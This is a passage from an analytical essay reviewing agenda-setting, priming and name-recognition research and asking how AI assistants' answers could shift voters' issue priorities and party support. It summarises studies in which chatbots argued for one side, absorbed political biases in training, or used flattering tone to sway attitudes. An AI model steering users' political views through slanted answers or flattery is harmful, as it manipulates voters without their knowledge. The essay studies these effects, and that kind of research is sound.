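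On the first day, the articles raised the number of posts in the policy area by 19.4%. The effect then shrank to nearly zero by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, which is 62.7% of an average day's volume or 10.4% of the week's. More people posted, so the increase didn't come only from a few enthusiasts posting more often. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

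This is unusually good causal evidence, since the week of publication was random. But King and colleagues measured public discussion, not what people thought important. A post complaining that the papers should stop going on about refugees counts the same as one from someone who has started to worry about refugees. The articles also moved the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points in the direction they favoured, so here too attention and stance changed together.

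*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four trials with the German news site Focus Online, with about 15,000 participants in all. The trials randomly assigned people to read true or made-up news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. What people read had a large effect on their factual knowledge but approximately no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences. This fits the first half of Cohen's remark but doesn't test the second, because all participants in a given trial read about the same topic and the trials didn't measure how important people thought the issues were.

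### Voice assistants in the Netherlands

All of this evidence comes from older media. The closest study of assistants is *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (Resendez and colleagues, 2025), on Google Assistant, a voice assistant that can play or read out news on request. The researchers surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands daily for a week in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Of these, 112 got their news mostly from Google Assistant, 126 from Facebook and 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS.

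Each day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important issues in the news. The researchers coded 3,965 answers and counted each as agreement if it was among the five issues that participants named most often that day. They expected NOS readers to agree most, because they all see much the same front page, and Facebook users to agree least, with Google Assistant users in between.

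The results did not support this hypothesis. NOS readers and Facebook users hardly differed, and Google Assistant users agreed less than either group in most comparisons. Resendez and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have tailored the news to each user's location and language, which would give its users less of a shared picture of the country's problems.

That explanation is a guess, because the study did not record what Google Assistant told anyone. It also did not assign people to a news source at random. People who choose to get news from a smart speaker may already have had unusual priorities or may follow the news less closely, and they probably also see news elsewhere. Agreement is also a poor test of influence. If an assistant told all its users that housing was the main issue and they believed it, they would agree with one another more. One would expect low agreement both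 from an assistant that gives everyone different news and from one that has no influence.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would vary which issues an assistant raises while keeping its stance the same. No such experiment appears to have been published. Most of the many experiments on chatbots and political opinion instead fix the issue and have the chatbot argue for one side.

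*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) drew on 697 political positions, assigned each participant an issue, and measured whether talking to a chatbot changed their attitude to it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models argued either for immigration or against the minimum wage, depending on the topic each participant was assigned. Such designs can show that a chatbot made people more favourable to immigration, but a person can become much more favourable to it without considering it one of the country's most important issues.

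Two other studies are closer to ordinary use of assistants, where nobody has told the model to persuade. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people saw mock search results on debated health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted attitudes and support for policies. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in response to simple queries, influenced readers' social and political opinions. The researchers attribute this to biases the models acquired in training. Both studies concern how a text treats a given topic, so neither shows what happens when an assistant chooses the topic.

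The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Participants would ask an assistant what the election is about. A random half would get an answer about housing and prices, and the other half would get an answer of the same length about immigration and crime. Independent coders would check that each answer set out the parties' positions evenly. A day later, and again after some weeks, the researchers would ask participants which issues matter most. They could use a question from *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment from the 2024 US elections, which asked participants to pick the policy issues most important to them from a list.

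Such an experiment would need many more people than the Yale newscasts had. Suppose 20% of voters would normally call housing the most important issue, and reading about it raises this to 25%. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Chatbot experiments of that size are now routine, so the gap probably reflects researchers' interests more than any practical obstacle.

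### When the user chooses the question

A newspaper's editors decide what goes on the front page before any reader sees it, whereas a conversation with an assistant starts with the user. Someone who asks how the parties would bring down rents already cares about rents, and the answer will be about rents. If researchers compared the issues in people's chats with the issues those people think important, they would find a close match even if the assistant had no influence. The Chapel Hill study already leaves cause and effect in doubt, and the doubt would be far greater here.

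An AI assistant has the most room to set the agenda when the user leaves the choice of issues open, as in "What is this election about?" or "What should I know before I vote?" Narrower questions also leave some room. When a user asks about rents, the assistant can explain them by a shortage of building land, interest rates or immigration, and mentioning immigration raises an issue the user didn't ask about.

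The people who ask open questions may also be the easiest to influence. McCombs explains differences in agenda-setting by people's *need for orientation*, which is high when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel uncertain about it. For newspapers, the correlation between the media's agenda and the public's was +0.29 among people with a low need for orientation, +0.59 with a moderate need and +0.68 with a high need. For television, it rose from +0.05 to +0.55. A voter who asks an assistant what an election is about presumably finds the election relevant and feels unsure about it. Unlike a television viewer, though, the voter can ask why the answer left out a subject such as the health service.

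Assistants also give different users different answers, which can hide their influence from opinion polls. Suppose an election has three issues, and 9,000 voters each ask an assistant what the election is about. Suppose also that 3% of the users who hear about an issue come to think it the most important when they would otherwise have named one of the other two. If the assistant always talks about housing, housing gains 270 people, which a good survey might detect. If it talks about a randomly chosen issue each time, 3,000 users hear about each one, and each issue gains 90 people. But each issue also loses 90 people to the other two, assuming the losses are evenly spread. The same number of people have changed their priorities, but the totals are unchanged, so a poll would not detect the effect. Detecting it would require comparing users who got different answers.

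The differences between answers are unlikely to be random. An assistant that remembers that a user rents a flat may bring up housing, and one that knows a user drives to work may bring up fuel prices. Each user would then hear that the election is about what already worried them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, an article on the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, warns that heavily personalised answers could splinter public debate in this way. It puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7%. How far debate splinters depends on what people type. In Norway's 2025 election campaign, chatbots emphasised much the same issues as news sites when asked conventional questions, but quite different ones when users mentioned their job or ideology.

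An assistant may also lack the repetition that gives the news much of its influence. In McCombs' account, people learn what matters from headlines, lead stories and the length of reports, day after day. The order of points in an answer and the space each one gets could work as similar cues, but many users will ask about an election only once or twice. The extra discussion that King and colleagues observed on Twitter faded within a week, and Iyengar and colleagues followed their viewers for no more than a day after the last broadcast. A single answer that mentions immigration first might well be forgotten by polling day. Someone who consults the same assistant every morning is in much the same position as a regular newspaper reader, except that nobody else gets the same answers.

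## Priming and how politicians are judged

People who read about immigration may come to think it more important, and may also start to judge the prime minister on it. The researchers who altered the Yale newscasts called the second effect *priming*. Iyengar and colleagues give the example of a presidential primary season in which the press becomes fascinated by a foreign crisis while the economy gets worse. If the public then worries more about the crisis and less about the economy, that is agenda-setting. If it rates the president mainly on how he handles the crisis, that is priming. Agenda-setting can occur without priming, since a voter may regard climate change as the world's most important problem and still ignore it when rating a mayor, who can do little about it.

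Psychologists also use the word "priming" for experiments with stimuli that people barely notice. In one, a smiley face that flashed on a screen for a fraction of a second supposedly changed attitudes to immigration. Other researchers have disputed that result, and many findings of this kind have failed to replicate. Those failures don't count directly against political priming, which involves nothing subliminal, since viewers know that they have just watched a four-minute story about weapons.

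The two do share an explanation, though. Iyengar and colleagues suggested that coverage of defence makes thoughts about defence easier to recall when someone later asks about the president. *Retrospective and Prospective Performance Assessments during the 2004 Election Campaign* (Malhotra and Krosnick, 2007) reports that researchers took this mechanism for granted until a study in 2000 tested it and found no evidence for it. People may instead treat heavy coverage as a hint that an issue is relevant, in which case priming would depend on how much they trust the source.

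### Ratings and weights

The usual model treats the overall judgment of a politician as a weighted sum. If a voter rates a leader *r₁* on one issue, *r₂* on another and so on, the overall judgment is

*J* = *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂* + … + *wₙrₙ*

where each weight *w* shows how much the issue counts, and the weights add up to 1. Priming is a change in the weights.

Suppose a voter rates a leader 7 out of 10 on the economy and 3 on immigration. If the two issues count equally, the leader's overall score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.0. If the voter then reads about immigration for a month and gives immigration a weight of 0.7, the score falls to 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2, even though the voter's rating of the leader on each issue hasn't changed.

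The change in the score is the shift in weight multiplied by the gap between the two ratings, or 0.2 × (3 − 7) = −0.8. A leader with the same rating on both issues would have lost nothing. Another voter, who rates the leader 3 on the economy and 7 on immigration, would raise the score by 0.8 after the same reading. The effect of attention to immigration on a leader's popularity therefore depends on what each voter already thinks.

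In *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns*, Bartels uses "persuasion" only for changes in the average ratings themselves. The same text can both prime and persuade. If the articles also convinced the first voter that the leader deserves only a 2 on immigration, the score would drop further, to 3.5.

Researchers can't directly observe how much weight people give an issue, so they infer it from differences between people. If people's approval of the leader on immigration tends to match their approval of the leader overall, immigration seems to count for a lot. The typical evidence for priming is that this correlation is stronger among people who have seen more coverage of the issue.

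### The newscasts and the Iran-Contra affair

The best-known experimental work on priming is *News That Matters* (1987), a book by the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder. The programme of experiments behind it began with the altered newscasts. After the week of viewing, participants also rated Jimmy Carter's performance on eight problems and his performance as president overall. The researchers then correlated the two, adjusting for party loyalty:

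| Problem | Date | Correlation among people who saw the stories | Correlation among people who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | November 1980 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence | February 1981 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | February 1981 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | February 1981 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the expected direction. The inflation stories hardly changed how important viewers thought inflation was, yet Carter's handling of it seemed to count for more in their overall judgment of him. One would expect this pattern if priming can occur without agenda-setting.

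But the groups were so small that, by a standard test for comparing two correlations, only the 1981 difference for defence is too large to be easily explained by chance. The results for Carter's perceived competence were also less consistent. In the first experiment, the correlation between his defence rating and his competence rating was 0.03 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.58 among those who did not. Priming should produce the opposite pattern. Iyengar and colleagues call the evidence considerable but imperfect. In later experiments, they found that priming was stronger when the stories portrayed the president as responsible for the problem.

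The Iran-Contra scandal allowed a test of priming outside the laboratory. In November 1986, Americans learned that officials in the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed the money to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The National Election Study, a large academic survey, interviewed some people before the disclosure and others after. Krosnick and Kinder (1990), in *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming*, compared the two groups and found that people interviewed after the news broke gave more weight to their views on intervention in Central America when rating Reagan's performance. The change was greatest for opinions most closely connected with the coverage. It was also larger among people who knew little about politics, and larger for ratings of Reagan's overall performance than for ratings of his character.

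This was a national survey about a real president, which makes it more convincing than an experiment in which a few dozen people watched television in an office. It is weaker in that the researchers didn't control the news. The scandal brought new facts about the administration's conduct as well as extra attention, and the people interviewed late may have differed from those interviewed early.

### Lenz's objection

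A stronger correlation between an opinion and support for a leader does not show which of the two has changed. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argued that researchers had often mistaken opinion change for priming. News about an issue tells some people where the parties stand on it, and many of them then adopt the position of the party they already prefer. Their opinion now matches their vote, so the issue appears to have gained weight even though it has not affected their vote.

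For example, suppose a survey asks 200 voters whether the country should close its coal plants and whether they support the leader of Party A, who wants to close them. Before the campaign, 100 voters favour closure and 100 oppose it, and half of each group supports the leader. After weeks of news about coal, 70% of those who favour closure support the leader, as do 30% of those who oppose it.

If priming explains this, 20 voters who favoured closure have started supporting the leader, and 20 who opposed it have stopped. On Lenz's account, all 200 voters feel the same about the leader as before, but 20 of his supporters have learned that he wants to close the plants and now agree with him. Another 20 voters, who support rival parties, have learned that their own parties want to keep the plants open and now agree with them.

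A survey that interviews new people each time can't distinguish the two accounts. A *panel*, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can do so by sorting voters according to what they thought before the campaign:

| Support for the leader among people who… | Before | After, if priming occurred | After, if voters adopted their party's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| favour closure at the time of the interview | 50% | 70% | 70% |
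| oppose closure at the time of the interview | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| favoured closure before the campaign | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| opposed closure before the campaign | 50% | 30% | 50% |

If priming occurs, voters' earlier opinions predict their later votes better than they predicted their earlier votes. Under Lenz's account, in which voters adopt their party's view, earlier opinions don't become better predictors, and earlier votes predict later opinions. When Lenz reanalysed four cases of supposed priming with panel data, he found little evidence of priming and much more evidence that voters had adopted their party's view. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst also report evidence that people will follow their leader to new policy positions.

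The objection applies mainly to opinions about policy, such as whether to close coal plants. A rating of 7 on the economy is a judgment of performance, and parties have no comparable position on how well the economy has done for voters to learn. Lenz himself concludes that Americans choose presidents on performance even when they disagree with the candidate's policies, according to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a news release about his book *Follow the Leader?*.

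Performance ratings have a similar problem, however, called *projection*. A viewer who already dislikes the president may watch a story about defence and then mark him down on defence because of that dislike. The overall rating then causes the issue rating, and the correlation between them rises just as it would under priming. Projection could also explain the Yale correlations.

### Replies and later tests

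Bartels redid his analysis of US presidential campaigns in response to an early version of Lenz's criticism. His data covered 6,926 people who voted for a major-party candidate in the six elections from 1980 to 2000. Each was interviewed during the autumn campaign and again after the election. He estimated how strongly people's views at the start of the campaign predicted their voting intentions at that time, and how strongly those views predicted their eventual votes.

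Early issue preferences had about twice as much weight in the eventual vote as in the voting intentions people stated two months earlier (a coefficient of 1.09 compared with 0.53). The weight of party loyalty and of perceptions of the economy rose by 17% each, and that of the candidates' images by 26%, though the rise for the economy was too small to distinguish from chance. The campaign that followed could not have caused these early views, so voters adopting their party's position would not explain this pattern. But more than half of the increase for issues came from the 1988 election, and without that year the increase is under 40%. All four weights also rose, perhaps partly because votes are less haphazard than early intentions.

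Other replies also find priming, at least for some voters. *Priming Under Fire* (Hart and Middleton, 2014) used a survey experiment to test priming against projection, and concluded that approval on an issue drives overall approval. *Issue Priming Revisited* (Matthews, 2017) pointed out that Lenz had largely excluded people who, in at least one interview, did not name a major party as their choice. With these people included, data from six national elections showed clear evidence of issue priming. This makes sense because people without a settled party have no party line to adopt and can change their vote more easily. It also suggests that an assistant would have most influence on undecided users, although in the caucusai poll undecided voters were less likely than others to expect to ask a chatbot about candidates.

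Tesler (2015) offers a way to reconcile the two sides in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*. He argues that attention tends to prime attitudes that people formed early and hold firmly, such as party loyalty and religiosity. When people hold an opinion only loosely, attention instead leads them to change it to fit their existing beliefs. An assistant that brought up religion might therefore change what a user's vote depends on. If it brought up the indexation of pensions, the user would be more likely to learn their party's position and agree with it.

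Other tests have found little or nothing. If priming works, an issue should gain weight in people's judgments of a politician when the media cover it more and lose weight when they cover it less. Malhotra and Krosnick looked for this in five national polls of about 1,000 people each between February and September 2004. The polls asked about George W. Bush's handling of the economy, Iraq and terrorism. Changes in the amount of coverage did not consistently predict changes in the weight of these issues, even though the theory predicts a clear effect among people who follow the news closely.

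Kobayashi, Miura and Inamasu (2017), in *Media Priming Effect*, repeated one of the early American experiments with Japanese students, using news about the relocation of US military bases in Okinawa. They registered their plan in advance and, unlike the original researchers, asked participants to rate the prime minister on the issue before they saw the news. They found no statistically significant priming. Because the country, issue and participants were different, this is weak evidence against the original claim, but the claim should be able to pass a test this careful.

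Priming probably occurs, but its effects are smaller and less dependable than the early experiments suggested. Bartels estimates that priming issue preferences changed the incumbent party's vote share by an average of 0.5 percentage points, and priming the economy changed it by 0.9. All this evidence comes from news media and election campaigns, not AI assistants.

When a user asks "Has the prime minister done a good job?", an assistant could influence how the user weighs different issues more directly than a newspaper could. The answer has to use some criteria, and a user who had none in mind may adopt them. The effect should be weaker for users who bring their own criteria, as Adam Johnson did when he raised immigration with ChatGPT.

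### How an issue can help a party that nobody mentions

*Issue ownership* is the public's association of an issue with the party it thinks handles it best. For instance, voters may trust a green party most on the environment and a conservative party most on crime. Parties therefore have a reason to talk about the issues they own. Bartels cites earlier research arguing that presidential candidates try to prime issues that favour them for historical or structural reasons.

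An assistant could have the same effect without intending it. Suppose a voter in the seven-party country rates Party A highly on the economy and Party D highly on the environment:

| Party | Economy | Environment | Overall, if the economy counts for 0.7 and the environment for 0.3 | Overall, if the economy counts for 0.4 and the environment for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
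| D | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Party D overtakes Party A once the environment's weight passes 3/7, or about 0.43. An answer that describes the election as a choice about the climate could push the weight past that point without naming Party D, even if it named Party A five times. A count of party names would then show a large skew towards Party A, although the answer mainly helped Party D. An audit therefore needs to count issues as well as parties.

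The advantage depends on several conditions, the most basic being that the voter already connects the issue with the party. Someone who has never heard of Party D has no rating of 8 to draw on, so talk of the climate will not bring the party to mind. Issue ownership therefore helps well-known parties most. Even well-informed voters may disagree with the general public about which party is best on an issue. A farmer who rates Party D at 2 on the environment will like the party less when the environment gains weight.

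Ownership is also a long-term reputation, and a bad spell in office can outweigh it. If Party D has run the environment ministry for four years and the rivers have become filthier, a discussion of the environment will remind voters of the rivers. Carter's defeat in 1980 shows that attention to a poor record can hurt a candidate badly. Voters already had strongly negative views of the economy when the autumn campaign began, and Bartels estimates that the growing weight of those views reduced Carter's share of the vote by about 3.3 points, the largest such effect in the six elections.

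An issue can also gain a lot of weight in voters' judgments and change the result very little if voters are evenly divided on it, because the gains and losses cancel out. In 2000, perceptions of the economy were only mildly positive and seem to have counted for less as the campaign went on. Commentators blamed the Democratic candidate, Al Gore, for not talking enough about prosperity. Bartels calculates that if the economy had counted as much as in the previous five elections, Gore's share of the vote would have risen by less than one percentage point.

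The weight may not change at all, because a user who asks how to cut emissions probably already cares about them, and one who thinks governments can't affect the climate has no reason to judge a party by it. Finally, if Lenz is right about a given issue, an answer about it will mostly lead committed supporters to adopt their own party's policy. That would be a political effect, but it would not win Party D any votes.

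### What a test of an assistant would have to measure

A researcher could test priming with much the same design as the missing agenda-setting experiment, with random groups of users reading answers about different issues. Because priming concerns how people judge politicians, the researcher would need to ask participants to rate a leader on each issue and overall, before and after they use the assistant, rather than only asking afterwards which issue matters most.

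Suppose half the participants read an answer about immigration (*T* = 1) and the other half read one about the economy (*T* = 0). Let *E* and *I* be each person's ratings of the leader on the economy and immigration before reading. The researcher could then fit this equation to the overall ratings given afterwards:

overall rating = *a* + *bE* + *cI* + *T*(*d* + *eE* + *fI*)

The coefficient *c* is the weight of immigration among people who read about the economy, and *c* + *f* is its weight among those who read about immigration. If priming occurs, *f* should be positive and *e* negative. The coefficient *d* allows for an answer that raises or lowers everyone's opinion of the leader by the same amount, whatever they thought of the leader's record.

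The equation uses the earlier ratings because the answer cannot have affected them, which deals with projection. The later issue ratings are still needed to check for persuasion. If people who read about immigration now rate the leader 2 instead of 3 on immigration, the answer has changed a rating, and the researcher should report that separately from any change in weights. To test Lenz's account as well, the researcher would have to ask people, both before and after they read the answer, which policies they favour and what they think the parties' policies are. It would be better to ask the first questions several days in advance, since a questionnaire about immigration might itself prime people.

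Such a test needs a large sample because it compares weights, not just averages. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, the two issue ratings correlate at 0.6, and the equation typically misses a person's overall rating by 2 points. The researcher would then need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 in immigration's weight, as in the example of the leader who fell from 5.0 to 4.2. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people per group, and a shift of 0.05 about 6,300.

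## Whether being named helps a politician or party

Priming works through opinions that voters already hold, so it can do little for a candidate they have never heard of. That candidate first needs name recognition, and campaigns pay for lawn signs that often show little more than a surname. If the signs work, being named by an assistant also helps a candidate, even without praise.

### How a mention could win support

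The simplest explanation is familiarity. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. They also misjudge why something feels familiar. *All Publicity is Good Publicity*, by Simons and Chabris, describes a 1989 experiment in which students read a list of obscure names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and later judged which names on a longer list belonged to famous people. Students who made the judgment straight away knew that Weisdorf was not famous. A day later, students were slightly more likely to think he was, because they recognised the name but no longer remembered why. A voter might likewise recognise a name on the ballot paper from an AI assistant's answer they have since forgotten.

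A mention may also affect a candidate's *viability*, or apparent chance of winning. Someone who keeps seeing a name may infer that the candidate has money and supporters, and many people would rather not waste their vote on someone who seems unlikely to win. A user who asks about an election with seven parties and reads about only three could reasonably conclude that the other four have no chance.

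Finally, a mention can put a party among the options a voter considers. Few people weigh up every name on a long ballot paper. A party's vote share is the share of voters who consider it multiplied by the share of those who then choose it. If 40% of voters consider Party D and a quarter of them choose it, it gets 10%. If mentions raise the share who consider it to 44% and the added voters choose it at the same rate, it gets 11%. The added voters will probably choose it less often, since people who had not considered Party D before are presumably a worse fit for it. This explanation suits assistants well because users often ask them for a list of options, but experiments on name recognition have concentrated on the other two explanations.

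The three explanations lead to different predictions. If mentions help by making a party familiar, their effect should grow with repetition. If they help by making the party seem viable, the effect should shrink once the voter sees a reliable poll. If they help by adding the party to the options a voter considers, most of the effect should come from the first mention, and the fifth should add little. In that case, a party's appearance rate (the percentage of answers that name it at least once) would matter more than its share of mentions.

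### The invented candidate Ben Griffin

Kam and Zechmeister (2013), in *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, ran three laboratory experiments on whether seeing a candidate's name, without any message, affects support. They invented two candidates, Mike Williams and Ben Griffin, and asked people which they would vote for. Two-thirds of those who knew nothing else chose Williams, who had the more common surname and came first in the list of answers. For other participants, the researchers repeatedly flashed Griffin's name on a screen, too briefly for them to be confident of having seen it. In this group support for Williams fell by "13 percent", according to Simons and Chabris. They presumably mean percentage points, since they add that Williams then won only narrowly, which would fit a fall from 67% to 54%.

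The flashes contained no information about Griffin, so persuasion by argument can't explain the result. Kam (2013) considers viability a key mechanism, with people shifting their support towards the more familiar candidate because they thought he had a better chance of winning. The effect faded when participants learned which candidate was the incumbent. Kam therefore limits the claim to races where voters have very little information, but notes that most choices on American ballots are like this.

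Experiments with barely visible stimuli have a poor replication record, so the researchers' field study is a useful addition. During a council election in Nashville, they put up four yard signs for a fictitious candidate, Griffin, outside a primary school and surveyed people three days later, the local radio station WPLN reported. The survey listed five real candidates, Griffin and another invented name. According to WHYY's *Campaign signs influence how we vote more than you might realize*, nearly a quarter of respondents put Griffin among their top three.

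That figure is less startling than it sounds, because anyone who picked three of the seven names at random would have included Griffin 43% of the time. The real evidence is Kam's comparison, in which people exposed to the signs supported Griffin more than people who were not. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people were not randomly assigned to pass the school.

### Real signs and radio advertisements

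Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of lawn signs on vote outcomes*, worked with campaigns in four American races (for Congress, mayor, state governor and county commissioner) and planted signs in randomly selected voting precincts. Of the 376 precincts, 88 were assigned signs. The outcome was the official vote count, a much better measure than survey answers. No single experiment was conclusive, but the four together suggested that signs helped the campaigns that used them, by about 1.7 percentage points on average according to Simons and Chabris.

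However, most of these signs did more than name someone. Three of the four indicated a party or an ideology. The sign in the Virginia governor's race attacked the Democrat, Terry McAuliffe, by imitating the "For Sale" notice on a used car. It named only him, so any benefit from being named would have worked against the group that paid for the sign. The congressional candidate's sign, which gave a name, an office and a web address, came closest to only naming someone. The 1.7 points are therefore a rough guide to the effect of signs, but not an estimate of the effect of being named.

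J-PAL, a centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, describes an experiment in mayoral elections with non-partisan radio advertisements that treated every candidate the same. The advertisements gave each candidate's party affiliation and the election date and encouraged listeners to vote, without evaluating any candidate. Researchers varied the size of the audience from 50 to 90 gross rating points, where one point is enough airtime to reach 1% of the population once. Each additional point cut the incumbent's average vote share by 0.078 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a medium-sized campaign of 70 points would lower the incumbent's share by about 5.5 percentage points.

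The most likely reason is that voters already knew the incumbent and had more to learn about the challengers. Much of the effect may have come from the party labels, which let listeners vote for their own side. Either way, equal treatment changed the result. An assistant that named every candidate equally often might also help the less familiar ones, compared with one that named nobody.

### Forty pages of the Rifaa News

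Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Headlines win elections*, came closer to separating the effect of naming a politician from the effect of how the politician is described. Participants imagined living in a country called Rifaa and clicked through 40 pages of its newspaper. They were asked to follow the prices of five stocks, with a bonus for investing in the best one. Each page also had a headline about a politician called either Smith or Jones, and the researchers chose at random which name would appear more often. Participants then voted for one of the two as the country's leader.

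| Experiment | Participants | Tone of the headlines | Headlines with the frequent name | Votes for the frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | Neutral to positive | 95% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 89 | Negative | 95% | 41.6% |
| 3 | 144 | Balanced | 95% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 143 | Balanced | 100% | 69.2% |

With balanced headlines, the frequent name won clearly both times. With negative headlines the advantage disappeared: 41.6% of 89 participants chose the frequent name, which is too close to half to show that the coverage did harm. Tone made more difference than frequency. The frequent name's share differed by 40 points between the positive and negative experiments, while in the balanced ones it beat an even split by 13 and 19 points. In the later experiments, participants also seemed to take media presence as a sign of a vigorous, assertive politician, which suggests another way that being named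 could help.

The fourth experiment is the closest to an assistant that omits a candidate, because one of the two names never appeared. But the participants had only the headlines to judge by, with no information about parties or records in office, and they voted immediately after seeing one name up to 40 times. The researchers also varied the tone between experiments rather than within one, so differences between the groups of participants could explain part of the gap.

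Real politicians seem to gain less. Pfister and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which people followed a politician's posts for a month. They came to feel more warmly toward the politician, but the researchers found no effect on how participants voted.

### News coverage in real campaigns

Eberl and colleagues measured party preferences during Austria's 2013 election with an online panel of 1,285 voters. They found substantial effects of tone and agenda bias but no clear effect of visibility. People who knew less about politics and had no attachment to a party were more susceptible to bias. Biased coverage could also reinforce the loyalty of people who already had a party.

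In *Are Perceptions of Candidate Traits Shaped by the Media?*, the same team (Eberl, Wagner and Boomgaarden, 2016) studied individual politicians in the same campaign. They compared 2,680 newspaper items and 1,794 press releases with the views of 927 voters, surveyed three times. Tone and agenda bias again had substantial effects on how voters rated political traits such as competence, and less clear effects on traits such as likeability. Visibility had no direct effect on either kind of rating, but it changed the effect of tone, which makes sense because praise can have more effect when it appears in many articles.

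Danish voters responded differently. *Effects of election news coverage* (2010) combined daily surveys of a total of 5,083 people during the 2007 election campaign with the content of the main television bulletins. It estimated the effects of visibility and tone in the same model. People became more inclined to vote for a party when it was more visible and when the tone of its coverage was more favourable.

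It isn't obvious why the Danish and Austrian results differ. The Danish data cover television and track daily changes, while the Austrian studies concern newspapers. The study that found "no clear effect" may also have included too few people (1,285) to detect a small one. The work on name recognition suggests that most Austrians may have already known the main parties and gained little from reading their names again. If so, visibility should matter most for new parties. The billionaire Frank Stronach's new party ran in Austria in 2013, but a billionaire's party is not typical of little-known parties.

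### Why support may also cause coverage

All three studies observed coverage that journalists had chosen, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A party that climbs from 5% to 12% in the polls is news, so support can produce coverage as easily as the reverse. If every newspaper gave each party space in exact proportion to its votes, space and votes would correlate perfectly even if no reader changed their mind.

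Readers' preferences can have the same result. Haselmayer and colleagues found that Austrian newspapers favoured messages from the parties their readers liked. One explanation they offered was that a party's supporters want to know how it reacted to a proposal, so newspapers report the reaction. They also expected journalists to pay more attention to ministers and party leaders, and politicians usually get those jobs by winning votes.

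Knowing whether coverage or support rose first helps, but it doesn't establish that one caused the other. If heavy coverage on Monday precedes a rise in support on Friday, a strong debate performance on Sunday may have caused both. Economists sometimes address this problem with an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the coverage and affects voters only through that change. A distant earthquake that pushes domestic politics off the front page might qualify. *Can media drive the electorate?* (Bantle, Dewenter and Thomas, 2018) applies the method to German news and voting intentions from 1998 to 2012. However, it measures the tone of the coverage, so even a perfect instrument would not show the effect of visibility.

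The same problem arises with assistants, which will probably mention large parties more often whether or not users notice. Only an experiment that randomly assigns which names users see can rule this out.

### Search rankings

*The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on digital visibility and elections. The five experiments involved a total of 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and one took place in India during the 2014 general election. In the basic design, participants read short descriptions of the candidates and gave their preferences, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and gave their preferences again. All participants could open the same web pages, but the order differed by group. One group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the second candidate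 at the top, and a third saw a mixed order.

The biased rankings increased the number of undecided voters who would vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more. If 50 out of 100 preferred that candidate before the search, at least 60 did afterwards. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. This is a very large effect, but participants had little to do except read about the candidates, and undecided voters are only part of any electorate.

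These results don't show that being named wins votes. The rankings placed material favouring one candidate high on the page and material favouring the rival lower down, where few people scroll far enough to read it. They therefore changed both how visible each candidate was and how positive an account of each candidate participants were likely to read. A test of visibility alone would have to rank neutral pages about one candidate above equally neutral pages about the other.

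*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) ran an experiment that gave participants search results either for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference, and varied whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly flattering. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes and flattery a smaller one. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before. As with unknown candidates, people were easiest to persuade when they knew little, but here the information always favored one side.

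### AI summaries and ordinary conversations

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, by Yiwei Xu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AI summaries shifted attitudes on health topics. The 2,004 American participants saw search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, and a 100-word summary appeared at the top of the page, in the middle or not at all. The summaries added no facts to those already in the search results.

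A summary that stressed benefits made people's attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale than no summary did, and one that stressed harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Moving the harm summary from the middle to the top increased its effect by 0.26 points. Moving the benefit summary increased its effect by 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. The summary's position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or on their support for a policy.

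The experiment suggests that a prominent place would make praise or criticism of a politician more effective, much as visibility changed the effect of tone in the Austrian study of candidates. But the experiment included no neutral summary, so it can't show whether a prominent text that takes no side has any effect, and its topics involved no candidates people could vote for. An effect on attitudes to raw milk might also be larger than one on attitudes to a party, because party loyalties often date from people's teens and views on raw milk rarely do.

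Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models influence people without being instructed to. Their 1,523 American participants each considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They either discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes before giving their answer or answered straight away. Some models were told to argue for one side. Others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The researchers chose these models because earlier tests had placed them towards the conservative or liberal end on that topic.

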